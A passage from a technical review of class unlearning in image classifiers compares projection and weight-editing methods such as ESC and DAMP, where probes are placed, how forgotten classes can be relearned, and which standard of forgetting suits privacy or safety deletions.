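2. Compute the singular value decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, in order of how much of the forget features they account for.
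3. Discard the first p per cent of these directions, and call the matrix of those that remain U_P.
4. Replace every feature vector h with U_P U_Pᵀ h before it reaches the head.

ESC needs only the forget images and one pass through the network. In a fully collapsed network, the features of every forget image would equal the class mean, so removing the first direction would give the same result as POUR-P. Real features are more spread out, so ESC removes more than one direction. The features of retained classes also lie partly along some of these directions. In one tested network, the cosine similarity between features of different classes was always above 0.5.

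The trained version, ESC-T, is meant to reduce this side effect by removing individual entries of U instead of whole columns. It multiplies each entry of U by a mask value that starts at 1, and trains only the mask values. The loss is the negative cross-entropy for forget images that the model still classifies correctly and zero for the others. Training stops when the model misclassifies all the forget images or when it reaches a step limit. A threshold then turns each mask value into 0 or 1.

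Lee and colleagues removed one class in ten from each dataset. The next table gives accuracy on held-out images, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Probe: retrained | Probe: ESC | Probe: ESC-T | Retain accuracy: original | Retain accuracy: ESC | Retain accuracy: ESC-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 44.40 | 8.23 | 25.07 | 86.57 | 85.59 | 86.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 87.80 (probably 57.80) | 0.59 | 8.05 | 79.70 | 74.21 | 76.73 |
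| Tiny-ImageNet, vision transformer | 63.30 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 90.24 | 90.57 | 90.57 |

The retrained figure for CIFAR-100 appears to be a misprint, because the harmonic mean reported beside it implies 57.80%. Both versions of ESC are far below retraining with either figure, which fits the researchers' aim of removing even knowledge that a model could learn from the retained data.

The trade-off between removing the class and keeping retain accuracy is clearest on CIFAR-100. ESC lowered retain accuracy by 5.5 points and left a probe accuracy of 0.59%. ESC-T lowered it by 3.0 points and left a probe accuracy of 8.05%. On the transformer, neither version reduced retain accuracy. A separate CIFAR-100 test showed that removing too many directions makes the results worse. The harmonic mean of the probe's accuracy on retained classes and its error on the forget class fell from 95.70 when 1.7% of the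 directions were removed to 74.05 when half were removed.

ESC's probe scores are hard to reconcile with the high score for POUR-P. If removing the main directions leaves the forget class's features near zero, those features form a cluster at the origin, which a ten-class probe with biases should be able to identify. But ESC's scores are near or below chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

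The probe's training could explain the difference. Feature vectors near zero have almost no effect on the probe's weights, so it can learn from them only through its biases. A probe without biases, or one whose biases had little time to adjust, would give all classes similar scores at the origin and perform at about chance level. A nonlinear probe could detect the class from the length of each feature vector alone. Training a probe with biases for longer and testing whether vector length identifies the class would show whether ESC removes the class information or leaves it in a form that this probe misses.

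### Editing the weights at several depths

POUR-P and ESC act on the input to the head. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) extends projection to earlier layers with a method called DAMP. DAMP divides a network into five stages and edits the weights of the layer that receives each stage's output. It needs images of both the forget class and the retained classes, but uses gradient descent only to train small probes.

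For each stage, let R be the matrix whose columns are the retained classes' mean feature vectors. DAMP finds the part of the forget class's mean that no combination of the retained means can reproduce:

d = μ_f − R R⁺ μ_f

R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, and R R⁺ μ_f is the closest point to μ_f among all combinations of the retained means. Dividing d by its length gives the direction to remove. If several classes are to be forgotten, DAMP computes one direction for each and converts them into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q. It then changes the next layer's weights W to

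W′ = W(I − αQQᵀ)

and leaves the biases alone. The number α sets the strength of the edit.

The mean feature of every retained class is orthogonal to Q, so the edit does not change the layer's response to it. The features of individual images can still have components along Q, which is one way the edit harms the retained classes.

DAMP depends on the features having a common offset. If the class means summed to zero, as they do in the idealised network after centring, μ_f would be minus the sum of the retained means. The residual d would then be zero and DAMP would skip the class. Features usually have an offset, because many networks set negative activations to zero. In a layer with no more dimensions than there are retained classes, the retained means will usually span the whole space, which also leaves no residual.

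#### How strong the edit is

DAMP sets α separately for each stage:

α = (2a − 1) × ℓ/L

where a is the held-out accuracy of a forget-versus-rest probe on the original model's features, ℓ is the stage's number and L is the number of stages. If a is below 0.5, α is zero. The formula gives small edits in early layers, whose features many classes share, and larger ones in deep layers. For example, a probe accuracy of 95% at stage 4 of 5 gives α = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

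With this value, the edit shrinks the component along the forget direction to 28% of its original size. That may be enough to change the model's prediction, but whenever α is below 1, an unpenalised linear probe can compensate with larger weights, as in the earlier example of a shrunken feature. At the first four stages, α cannot exceed 0.8, so any complete removal must come from the last stage or from the combined effect of several edits and the nonlinear layers between them.

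DAMP also computes all its directions once, from the original model. After it edits an early layer, the later layers receive features that differ from those used to compute their directions. Hatami and colleagues accept this to avoid repeated passes through the data. They also note that describing a class by its mean may work badly if its features form several groups or spread unevenly.

#### Results

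DAMP brought forget accuracy to zero in every setting tested. The next table gives retain accuracy for the tests that removed several classes, in the order original / retrained / DAMP. Each figure comes from a single choice of forget classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 2 classes | CIFAR-100, 5 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer convolutional network | 89.66 / 92.94 / 90.34 | 67.57 / 68.13 / 67.42 | 54.78 / 54.69 / 34.68 |
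| ResNet-18 | 84.61 / 87.96 / 83.92 | 59.64 / 59.55 / 60.84 | 53.34 / 53.15 / 52.12 |
| Vision transformer | 74.44 / 79.10 / 80.16 | 48.03 / 46.80 / 47.96 | 37.48 / 37.07 / 37.40 |

Accuracy on the retained classes usually fell only slightly, but the five-layer network lost 20 points on Tiny-ImageNet. When Hatami and colleagues varied α, weaker edits left some accuracy on the forgotten class, and stronger edits lowered accuracy on the retained classes.

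These accuracies cannot show whether the features changed, because logit masking, which changes no features, also had zero forget accuracy and kept 54.92% retain accuracy in the setting where DAMP did worst. The researchers therefore introduced a selectivity score, which uses probes to measure how much more a method weakens evidence of the forget class than evidence of the retained classes. A method scores badly if it damages all classes equally or changes only the head.

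When cats and dogs were the forget classes in a five-layer network, most existing methods had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity. DAMP scored much higher and came closer to the retrained model. In another test, with frogs as the forget class, DAMP also produced a pattern of similarities between classes closer to the retrained model's than the competing methods did. Selectivity combines effects on the forget class and the retained classes in a single number, so it cannot replace comparing probe accuracies with those of a retrained model.

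### Where to place the probe

An edit to the weights that read the features has the same effect on the next layer as an edit to the features themselves:

[W(I − αQQᵀ)]h = W[(I − αQQᵀ)h]

The two forms give different probe results, however. If the edit is part of the weights, h is unchanged, so a probe on h is as accurate as before. Measuring the edit's effect requires a probe on the output of the edited layer, or on h after multiplication by I − αQQᵀ.

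Probes are usually placed at the input to the head. For DAMP, a probe there can detect the effects of the edits at the first four stages but not the last and usually strongest edit, which changes the head's own weights and so affects only the class scores. Testing the complete method therefore takes two probes, one at the input to the head and one on the scores. In a residual network, shortcut connections also carry features past some layers, so if an edit covers only the main path, a probe should read the features after the two paths join again.

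The same equation, W(Ph) = (WP)h, applies to POUR-P and ESC, so either projection can be merged into the head, which makes the method a form of head-only unlearning. A probe placed after the projection measures what someone can learn from the features the system passes on. Yong and colleagues must have placed theirs there, because POUR-P's probe accuracy was about 15 points below the original model's. Anyone with the model's weights can instead place a probe before the projection, which would give the original accuracy.

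The right position for the probe therefore depends on what an attacker can access. If a company keeps the encoder on its servers and sends customers only projected features, the probe belongs after the projection. If the company releases the weights, probing must also cover every layer before the edit, and POUR-P and ESC offer no more protection than deleting a row of the head. Class-mean training, COLA and POUR-D change the encoder's weights, so a probe at the input to the head is a fair test of them in both cases. Earlier layers may still contain more information about the class.

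### Adversarial erasure and one-point contraction

*Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial method. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the features of forget images from those of unseen validation images, while training the encoder to make this classifier fail and to preserve accuracy on the retained data. The validation images come from the same distribution as the forget images. If the forget set is a whole class, success would therefore make the features of its training images resemble those of unseen images of the same class, and a probe may still recognise both. To remove the class information itself, the classifier would have to compare forget images with retained ones. Even then, a newly trained probe might still detect the class.

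*OPC* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces one-point contraction, which trains the encoder to contract the features of all forget images towards a single point. This removes the differences between individual images, leaving an attacker less information with which to reconstruct them. In the paper's experiments, the method was better than earlier ones at resisting both reconstruction and attempts to restore the class without further training. However, a probe can still identify the class by its position unless the features of retained images lie near the same point.

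## What the residue does when the model is trained further

Leftover class information does not affect a model's outputs as long as the model's head does not use it. But people often train a released model further, for example to adapt it to a new task or to carry out another deletion request. Dolgova and colleagues asked whether an unlearned model that matches a retrained one before such training will still match it afterward.

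### One update of the head

Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model give the same scores on every image in a set but have different features. Further training freezes both encoders and updates each head on a single image i. Let h_i be the image's feature vector in one of the models and g_i = p − q its error, which is the same in both models because their scores agree. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the head's weights to W − η g_i h_iᵀ, so the scores of image j change by

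−η (h_i · h_j) g_i

The step moves every image's scores along the same line, by an amount that depends on how well the image's features align with those of image i. A Gram matrix K contains these inner products for all pairs of images, with K_ij = h_i · h_j. Since g_i is the same in both models, their scores for image j can now differ only if their values of K_ij differ. Squaring the differences and adding them up gives

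Σ_i D_i² / (η² |g_i|²) = ‖K(retrained) − K(unlearned)‖²

Here D_i² is the total squared difference between the two models' scores after an update on image i alone. The right-hand side adds up the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices. If every error g_i is nonzero, the models still give the same scores after each of these updates only if their Gram matrices are identical.

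The two networks in the proof by Yong and colleagues produce identical scores, but the second adds a vector z to the features of every forget-class image. If z is at right angles to all the original feature vectors, the inner product between any two forget-class images is larger by |z|² in the second network, and all other inner products are the same. One update on a correctly labelled forget-class image then raises the class's score on all forget-class images by η(1 − p_f)|z|² more in the second network than in the first. Retained images get no such extra increase, so z helps the second network recognise the class after the update, although it had no effect on the scores before.

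The theorem divides by the size of the error, so it does not show how large the divergence will be in practice. A confident model has almost no error on retained images, so updates on them reveal little. Its error on correctly labelled forget images is large, which makes relearning a sensitive test. The theorem covers only a single training step with the encoder frozen.

### When deletion calls for a new feature

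An unlearned model may also lack features that retraining would produce. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case in which deleting a small share of the data causes the retrained model to learn a feature the original model never had.

Each example has a label y of 1 or −1, a number s = cy that gives the label away (the shortcut), and two further numbers z₁ and z₂, each 1 or −1 at random. In the retained group, y = z₁z₂. In the forget group, which makes up a share ε of the data, y = −z₁z₂. Neither z₁ nor z₂ predicts the label alone, but their product does within each group. The construction multiplies both numbers by √ε in the retained group and by √(1 − ε) in the forget group. The product's contribution to the gradient grows with the square of this factor, so the two groups contribute

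(1 − ε) × ε and −ε × (1 − ε)

The forget group's effect on the product cancels that of the remaining data, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the forget group, the retrained model also learns the product. The product's weights grow in proportion to their current size, while the shortcut's weight grows more steadily, so the shortcut eventually becomes negligible compared with the product.

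Random labelling does not reproduce this change. The ratio of the shortcut's strength to the product's strength settles at (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the forget group's share of the data. When that share is 1%, the ratio is 49.5. Adding training on the retained data does not change the ratio. Gradient ascent reaches the retrained model's balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

The example is artificial. A 1% group can cancel the signal from the other 99% only because its own signal, measured by the squared factor, is 99 times as strong. The forget group also contains both labels, so this is not class unlearning. The example still shows why a projection, which can only subtract from the features, cannot always turn an original model into a retrained one.

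### Transfer to a new task

Dolgova and colleagues then looked for missing features in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They removed one class from each of the dataset's 20 groups of related classes, or 20% of the training data. They trained 20 models of each kind with different random seeds and identified patterns of response to images that recurred across the retrained models. Their measure, feature discrepancy, is 0 if the unlearned models have a close match for every such pattern, and it rises as more patterns, or stronger ones, are missing.

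The researchers froze each encoder and trained a new head to classify the flower photographs in Flowers-102, to see whether missing features mattered. The table shows some of the results. Influence unlearning estimates how deleting the data would change the weights and applies that change directly.

| Model | Feature discrepancy | Flowers-102 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
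| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 | 0.0 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71 | – |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 | 100.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 | 0.0 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.139 | 79.62 | 0.3 |
| Random labelling | 0.160 | 75.46 | 0.4 |

Random labelling lost almost 15 points on flowers. This loss is damage from unlearning. Residual class information cannot explain it, because the original model has all of that information and transfers about as well as the retrained one. Even fine-tuning on the retained data, which uses no forget images, lost more than 10 points. The unlearning runs used learning rates of at least 0.0001, compared with 0.00005 for the original training, so they may have overwritten useful features from pretraining. Influence unlearning avoided the damage, but the model it produced had not forgotten anything.

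The researchers also added the missing features from retrained models to the unlearned ones, which recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not. This comparison is not decisive, because the random features were combinations of what the unlearned model already computed and so give a linear head no new information. Adding other features from the retrained model would have been a stricter control.

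### Training on retained data alone

If ordinary training on the retained data brought back a forgotten class, the model's owner could restore it by accident. According to *Source-Free Class Relearning*, *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on retained data alone can reverse the unlearning of individual examples in vision classifiers. Dolgova and colleagues add that *From Dormant to Deleted* relates this relearning to how far the weights have moved from those of the original model.

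A whole class is less likely to return this way. When a model forgets only some photographs of cats, the retained data still contain other cats, and training on them supports the label "cat". After class unlearning, no retained image has the forgotten label, and training on each one lowers that class's score. Consistent with this account, Dolgova and colleagues replaced each model's head with a new one trained only on the retained data and found that forget accuracy was 0.0% for every method, including influence unlearning, whose own head had still recognised all the forget images. They kept the encoder frozen, so their results do not rule out the class returning when the whole network is trained.

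They also show that training on retained data can make very different encoders look alike. To expose the differences, they included half of the forget images when training the new head, then tested it on all of them. Models whose features differed more from those of the retrained models generally also differed more in forget accuracy. Some had higher forget accuracy than the retrained models and others had lower, so a mismatch in features does not always make a class easier to relearn. Representation Unlearning, a method that modifies features directly, came closest to retraining on the standard accuracy measures, but it had the largest feature mismatch on the forget images and one of the largest accuracy gaps after this partial relearning.

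### Relearning from five images

Yong and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned and retrained models on five forget images and counted the epochs until forget accuracy on test images reached 90%. They also recorded how well each model still recognised the retained classes at that point.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retain accuracy at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71 |
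| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SCRUB appears to relearn the class fastest, but its high forget accuracy is weak evidence of recovery because its retain accuracy was zero, meaning it no longer recognised any other class. The retrained models had the same problem to a lesser degree, losing roughly half of their retain accuracy by the time they reached 90% forget accuracy. SSD and POUR-D recovered the class sooner than the retrained models and lost much less retain accuracy, which is better evidence that their features still distinguish it from the other classes.

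Probe accuracy does not always predict relearning. Amnesiac unlearning had slightly higher probe accuracy than SSD and POUR-D, yet none of its runs reached the threshold. With only three runs per method, small differences in speed mean little. The difference between SSD and the retrained models is clearer, because their ranges do not overlap for either epochs or retain accuracy.

Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal class information that remains in the features. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on a few forgotten examples for one epoch. This mostly failed to restore the class, except in some models unlearned by Boundary Shrink, whose general accuracy then fell sharply. But a test based on the average features of the same few images recovered the class from models produced by various unlearning methods, sometimes with only one image.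 They chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retained classes by no more than one percentage point. They attribute the test's success to forgotten classes remaining clustered in the features.

### Does the test teach the class again?

One objection to relearning from labelled images is that it may teach the model the class from scratch. The same objection applies to a linear probe or a new head trained on 2% of the data.

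*Source-Free Class Relearning* tries to avoid this problem by using no real images to relearn the class. Its audit requires the unlearned model's weights and the identity of the forgotten class. It generates synthetic feature vectors, uses them to update only the head, and then tests the model on real images. The result is a relearning score, the harmonic mean of two numbers:

score = 2R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

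R_f is the gain in forget accuracy, and R_r is 1 minus any loss in retain accuracy, with both accuracies on a scale from 0 to 1. If forget accuracy rises from 0% to 50% and retain accuracy falls by three percentage points, the score is 2 × 0.97 × 0.50 / 1.47, or about 0.66.

Even without real images, the audit is still partly open to the objection, because on CIFAR-10 it raised forget accuracy to an average of 32.7% in retrained ResNet-18 models, which had never seen the class. The study therefore subtracts the audit score of a model retrained without the same class, as in the excess over retraining for probe accuracy. This subtraction also works for tests with real images, because both models receive the same new information.

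The study also ran Ha and colleagues' test with five real images on the same models. The next table gives the average forget accuracy (%) over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the audit's average relearning score. DELETE trains the model towards the original model's predictions with the forget class masked out. Learn to Unlearn uses adversarial changes to the forget images and needs no retained data.

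| Model | After unlearning | After the five-image test | After the audit | Audit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 10.5 | 32.7 | 0.48 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 75.9 | 95.2 | 0.96 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 70.9 | 96.2 | 0.95 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 44.4 | 80.9 | 0.82 |
| Random labelling | 12.8 | 41.5 | 71.6 | 0.74 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.0 | 40.9 | 70.5 | 0.73 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 8.7 | 24.8 | 58.9 | 0.67 |
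| Gradient ascent | 7.5 | 25.0 | 56.8 | 0.66 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.0 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 0.47 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 1.8 | 23.1 | 0.37 |

Seven of the ten methods clearly exceed retraining on both tests. SCRUB and fine-tuning are close to retraining on the audit, and NegGrad+ is below it. On the five-image test, all three are below retraining. The objection therefore has merit for these three methods, but it cannot explain the results for the other seven.

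The study emphasises each method's largest excess across the ten classes because it treats the audit as a worst-case test. Every method has a positive excess by that measure, including fine-tuning (+0.18) and NegGrad+ (+0.11). But the averages are a better guide to how many methods leave a residue, because the largest of ten differences will often be positive by chance even when a method matches retraining on average.

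#### Other datasets and networks

The number of methods above retraining changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, eight methods had higher average forget accuracy than retraining after the audit. These now included SCRUB, at 75.0% compared with 46.7% for retraining, while SalUn fell below retraining at 35.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, only random labelling and Bad Teacher were above retraining after the audit, but the five-image test put every method at least 30 points above the retrained average of 4.2%. Each Tiny-ImageNet figure covers ten classes with 50 test images each, but a disagreement this large must come mainly from differences between the tests.

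The results for ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, show most clearly why the control matters. When the model was retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, the test with five real images still recovered an average of 65.9% of that class. The synthetic audit recovered only 12.4% from the retrained model but 98.7% after random labelling, so in this case it separates the two models much better than the real-image test does.

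#### What the audit may be detecting

The theory behind the audit explains little of this variation. *Source-Free Class Relearning* proves that a single update on the synthetic vectors tends to favour the forgotten class if the average of those vectors aligns well enough with the average of the class's real features. But when the researchers measured this alignment on CIFAR-10, it did not track the final scores. NegGrad+ scored low despite positive alignment for several classes, while DELETE and Bad Teacher scored very high with alignments near zero.

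The audit may partly detect unfamiliarity instead of the class, because it tends to assign uncertain regions of the feature space to the forgotten class. After Bad Teacher unlearning, the model's average confidence was 0.26 on forget images and 0.96 on retained images that it classified correctly. A head could recover the class by giving its label to any image on which the model has low confidence. Bad Teacher may score especially high because it trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the forget images. Subtracting the retrained model's score does not remove this effect if that model is more confident on the missing class. Testing the updated head on images from outside the dataset would show whether it detects the forgotten class or anything unfamiliar.

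The researchers also used a held-out validation set to decide when to stop the audit, but they do not say whether it contained real images. If it did, the audit used some real data.

A failed audit is also weak evidence of forgetting. After DELETE had removed five CIFAR-100 classes, the audit recovered 0% of their images, but the five-image test recovered 39%. When DELETE removed ten classes, the audit recovered 16.5%. With several forgotten classes, matching the audit's synthetic vectors to classes involves guesswork, and a poor match can hide information that is still present.

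### Scattering the forgotten class

Ha and colleagues propose a defence called Spotter, which they add to an existing unlearning method. One part of its loss spreads out the features of the forget images, so that the average of a few images no longer represents the class. The other part protects nearby retained classes by training the model to match the original model's predictions on forget images with small adversarial changes, with the forget class masked out. The researchers report that Spotter neutralises their few-image test on CIFAR, Tiny-ImageNet and CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photographs.

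Spotter's dispersion loss acts directly on the property that the few-image test uses, so passing that test is only weak evidence that the class can't be recovered in other ways. A linear probe with enough labelled images may still identify the class, as with the scattered classes in retrained CIFAR-10 models. A fairer evaluation would also use a full linear probe to compare Spotter with a retrained model.

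## What should count as forgetting a class

An unlearned model can pass one test of forgetting and fail another, so the test has to fit the purpose of the deletion. Researchers use three standards. The output standard requires only that the model's predictions no longer show the class. The retraining standard requires that nobody can distinguish the model from one trained without the class. The complete-removal standard requires that nobody can recognise the class from the features.

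### The output standard

Many people see only a classifier's predictions. If a company keeps the weights and features on its servers and returns a single label per image, its users have no features to train a probe on. Editing the head is then a solution that takes little compute and does little or no harm to the retained classes.

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, made a similar tradeoff for models with convex losses. They let a deletion algorithm keep a secret internal state and required only the published model to be statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. This made deletion more efficient but required more trust in the system's security, as keeping features private also does. Their published output is a full set of weights, so even this weaker guarantee covers much more than predictions.

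A second argument for the output standard is that feature differences do not matter if they do not change the head's output. The argument draws on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which is about interpretability experiments, not unlearning. In these experiments, researchers alter a network's activations to learn what they encode, and the altered activations are often unlike any the network would produce itself. The paper calls a change v to the activations h harmless to the computation of a layer W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. It adds that harm depends on the claim someone wants to make, so a change can be harmless to a claim about outputs and still undermine a claim about the intermediate steps.

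Dolgova and colleagues applied this idea to unlearning and replied that such harmlessness rarely lasts once the head changes. Suppose the unlearned head gives the same scores to the retrained and unlearned features. After one training step on image i, using the unlearned features, the scores still agree only if every image x satisfies

(h_retrained(x) − h_unlearned(x)) · h_unlearned(i) = 0

If the training images' features span the whole feature space, the difference can stay harmless under all these updates only if the two encoders are identical. The features of a fully collapsed ten-class network do not span the space, because they take only ten distinct values and the space has 512 dimensions.

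The formula also shows that, as in the earlier example with the added vector z, training the head on retained images can leave the difference hidden, but training it on a single forget-class image exposes it. Exposing the difference therefore requires a labelled image of the class and a way to update the head.

The output standard is adequate unless the company releases the weights, returns feature vectors for image search or lets customers fine-tune the model. The corresponding test examines everything the service returns, including any probabilities.

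### The retraining standard

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They would call other goals suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment. Their main reason is that the retraining standard defines both what must be removed and how to judge success. A low score on questions about the deleted data defines neither, since a retrained model may answer some of them correctly and a model that refuses every question would score even lower.

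In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain that matching a retrained model removes only the extra knowledge gained from training on the forget set. They call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour from a few representative examples, so the two papers use the same word for different goals. In class unlearning, the goals coincide if the forget set contains every training example of the class, but differ if the encoder was pretrained on images of the class that the forget set leaves out.

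Under this standard, class information in the features counts as residual only if it exceeds what models retrained without the class contain. A probe accuracy of 77% is acceptable if retrained models also reach 77%, but scoring far above or far below them is a failure.

Neel and colleagues state the requirement with two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

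and the same holds with the two models exchanged. S could contain all the models on which a probe exceeds some accuracy, so the guarantee also covers probes. Suppose that 5% of retrained models exceed it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at most about 6.5% of unlearned models can do so.

Neel and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind only for convex losses, which excludes deep networks. For deep networks, evaluators can compare an unlearned model with a sample of retrained ones, as Yong and colleagues did. A model outside the range of the retrained models differs from them, but one inside that range may still differ in ways the test does not measure. Yong and colleagues therefore present their comparison as a diagnostic, not a universal rule for unlearning.

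### The complete-removal standard

Lee and colleagues, who developed the projection method ESC, argue that retraining is too lenient a standard. If the model still recognises the class through what it learned from other data, the person who requested the deletion sees no difference and cannot fully trust it. Anyone with access to the features could also exploit the remaining information about the class. Lee and colleagues therefore aim for what they call "knowledge deletion" and seek the lowest possible probe accuracy on the forget class, whatever a retrained model would score.

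They still use the retrained model as the reference for membership inference, which conflicts with the aim of removing more class information than retraining does. On CIFAR-100, for example, ESC left the forgotten classes far harder to probe than retraining did. Someone who probed the ESC model for many classes could use such a gap to identify the removed ones.

The standard must also specify a layer and a family of probes before anyone can test it. A sufficiently flexible probe can recognise the class from the pixels of the input image, so removal can apply only from the chosen layer onwards and only to the chosen probes.

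#### Why similar classes make removal costly

CIFAR-100 groups leopards, lions, tigers, wolves and bears together as related classes. Suppose an encoder represents each of the first four classes with two numbers. The first number is 1 for big cats and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 for a striped coat, 0 for a plain coat and −1 for a spotted coat. Tigers are then at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0), wolves at (0, 0) and leopards at (1, −1).

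To forget leopards, we could delete the coat number. Both leopards and tigers would then coincide with lions, so the model would lose accuracy on lions and tigers, the two retained classes. We could instead replace negative coat values with zero. Leopards would still coincide with lions, but tigers would stay separate, so the model would keep its accuracy on the retained classes. However, the encoder would be less general because it could no longer represent spots, which someone might need later to distinguish cheetahs from lions.

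Even after the second edit, a two-way probe can do better than chance by predicting "leopard" for every image at the point that lions and leopards share. To reduce the probe to chance, the encoder would have to spread leopards over all the retained classes in the same proportions as the retained images. Lions that look like leopards, such as spotted cubs, would probably be scattered too.

Removing all information about a class is a stricter standard than matching a model retrained without it. Probes on Gao and colleagues' retrained networks recognised about 85% of a missing CIFAR-100 class when four related classes remained in the data. Complete removal would have to undo much of what the encoder learned from those related classes.

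#### How large the cost is

In Lee and colleagues' results, probe accuracy on the retained classes drops on only one of three datasets. The table gives these accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Original | ESC | ESC-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.96 | 86.56 | 86.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.54 | 65.74 | 71.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 88.57 | 88.88 | 88.81 |

On CIFAR-100, the trained version, ESC-T, removed most of the class information without lowering the probe's accuracy on the retained classes. ESC removed a few points more, but its retained accuracy was six points lower than ESC-T's. The other two rows do not rule out a loss of generality, because the probe was tested on classes that the encoder had already learned.

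There is better evidence on who bears the cost. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, removed the digit 9 from an MNIST classifier by gradient ascent and by random labelling. Compared with retraining, accuracy fell most on the digits whose features were closest to those of the 9s. They also analysed gradient ascent on one deleted example x_f in linear regression. To leading order, the expected squared error on a retained example x_q exceeds the retrained model's by an amount proportional to

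(x_q · x_f)²

Doubling the inner product therefore quadruples the damage. For random labelling in a logistic model, they showed that training on all the retained data can repair predictions on that data, but not on new examples that share a component with the deleted ones. A check on retained training images could miss this damage.

Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to targets that conflict with what retraining would produce. To remedy this, they train a small network on the retained images closest to the forget set and use its predictions as targets for the forget images. When they deleted part of a CIFAR-100 class, this method brought the unlearned model much closer to a retrained one. It is of little use for complete removal, which requires the model to differ from a retrained one on and around the forgotten class.

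Evidence on generality is less direct. In the flower test by Dolgova and colleagues, Representation Unlearning, which changes the features directly, reached 85.61%, almost five points below retraining. Plain fine-tuning on the retained data did even worse, so removing class information is not the only cause of the loss. A more direct experiment would remove information about leopards from the encoder as completely as possible, then test it on other spotted animals.

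### Who needs which standard

A person who withdraws photographs from a face recognition system may want them to have no further influence. The retraining standard fits that request, and Triantafillou and colleagues classify privacy deletions as untraining. But developers design face recognition features to distinguish people who were not in the training data, so a retrained system might still identify the person from one new photograph.

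If the person wants never to be recognised, Lee and colleagues' standard comes closer to what they want. When they tested ESC on a dataset of face identities, maps showed that the image regions that most affected the prediction shifted from the face towards the background. The maps do not show whether a probe could still identify the person, and making one face unrecognisable might cause errors on similar faces, such as those of siblings. Forbidding the operator to enrol the person again would address the problem more directly.

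The case for the retraining standard is clearest for a data owner whose work a company used without permission. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised mathematical reasoning data. Blocking the original questions is not enough if the model keeps a general skill it gained from them. It may keep the skill only if a model trained without that data would also have it.

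A developer removing a harmful ability may need to do more than match a retrained model, because a retrained model could acquire the same ability from the remaining data. The developer also has to decide what the ability includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting how to make bombs means losing only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. Reliable control of the outputs may be sufficient if the weights stay private, but if they are public, the useful measurement is how much data and computing an attacker needs to restore the ability.

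### Concepts without a set of labels

Unlike an image class, a concept to be forgotten usually doesn't come with labelled examples of what to forget and what to keep. Yoon and colleagues note that "forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of film adaptations. Each reading would require a different probe.

#### Images and captions

In *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025) studied a case between a class and an open-ended concept. They removed "dog" from CLIP and from MERU, a similar model that places images and captions in a curved space suited to hierarchies. Both models classify an image by finding the caption whose vector is closest to the image's vector. Part of the unlearning loss pushes dog photos away from their captions.

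The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. "By caption" is the models' usual way of classifying, and "by probe" uses a new linear classifier on the image features.

| Model | Dogs by caption, before | Dogs by caption, after | Dogs by probe, after | Other classes by probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.4 | 21.2 | 85.2 | 89.9 |
| MERU | 94.6 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 89.3 |

The caption vectors work like the rows of a classifier's head, so moving the dog captions can hide the dog class, just as reversing a weight vector hides a class. In plots of MERU's vectors, the dog captions moved towards the cat captions while the images stayed grouped by class, which fits this account.

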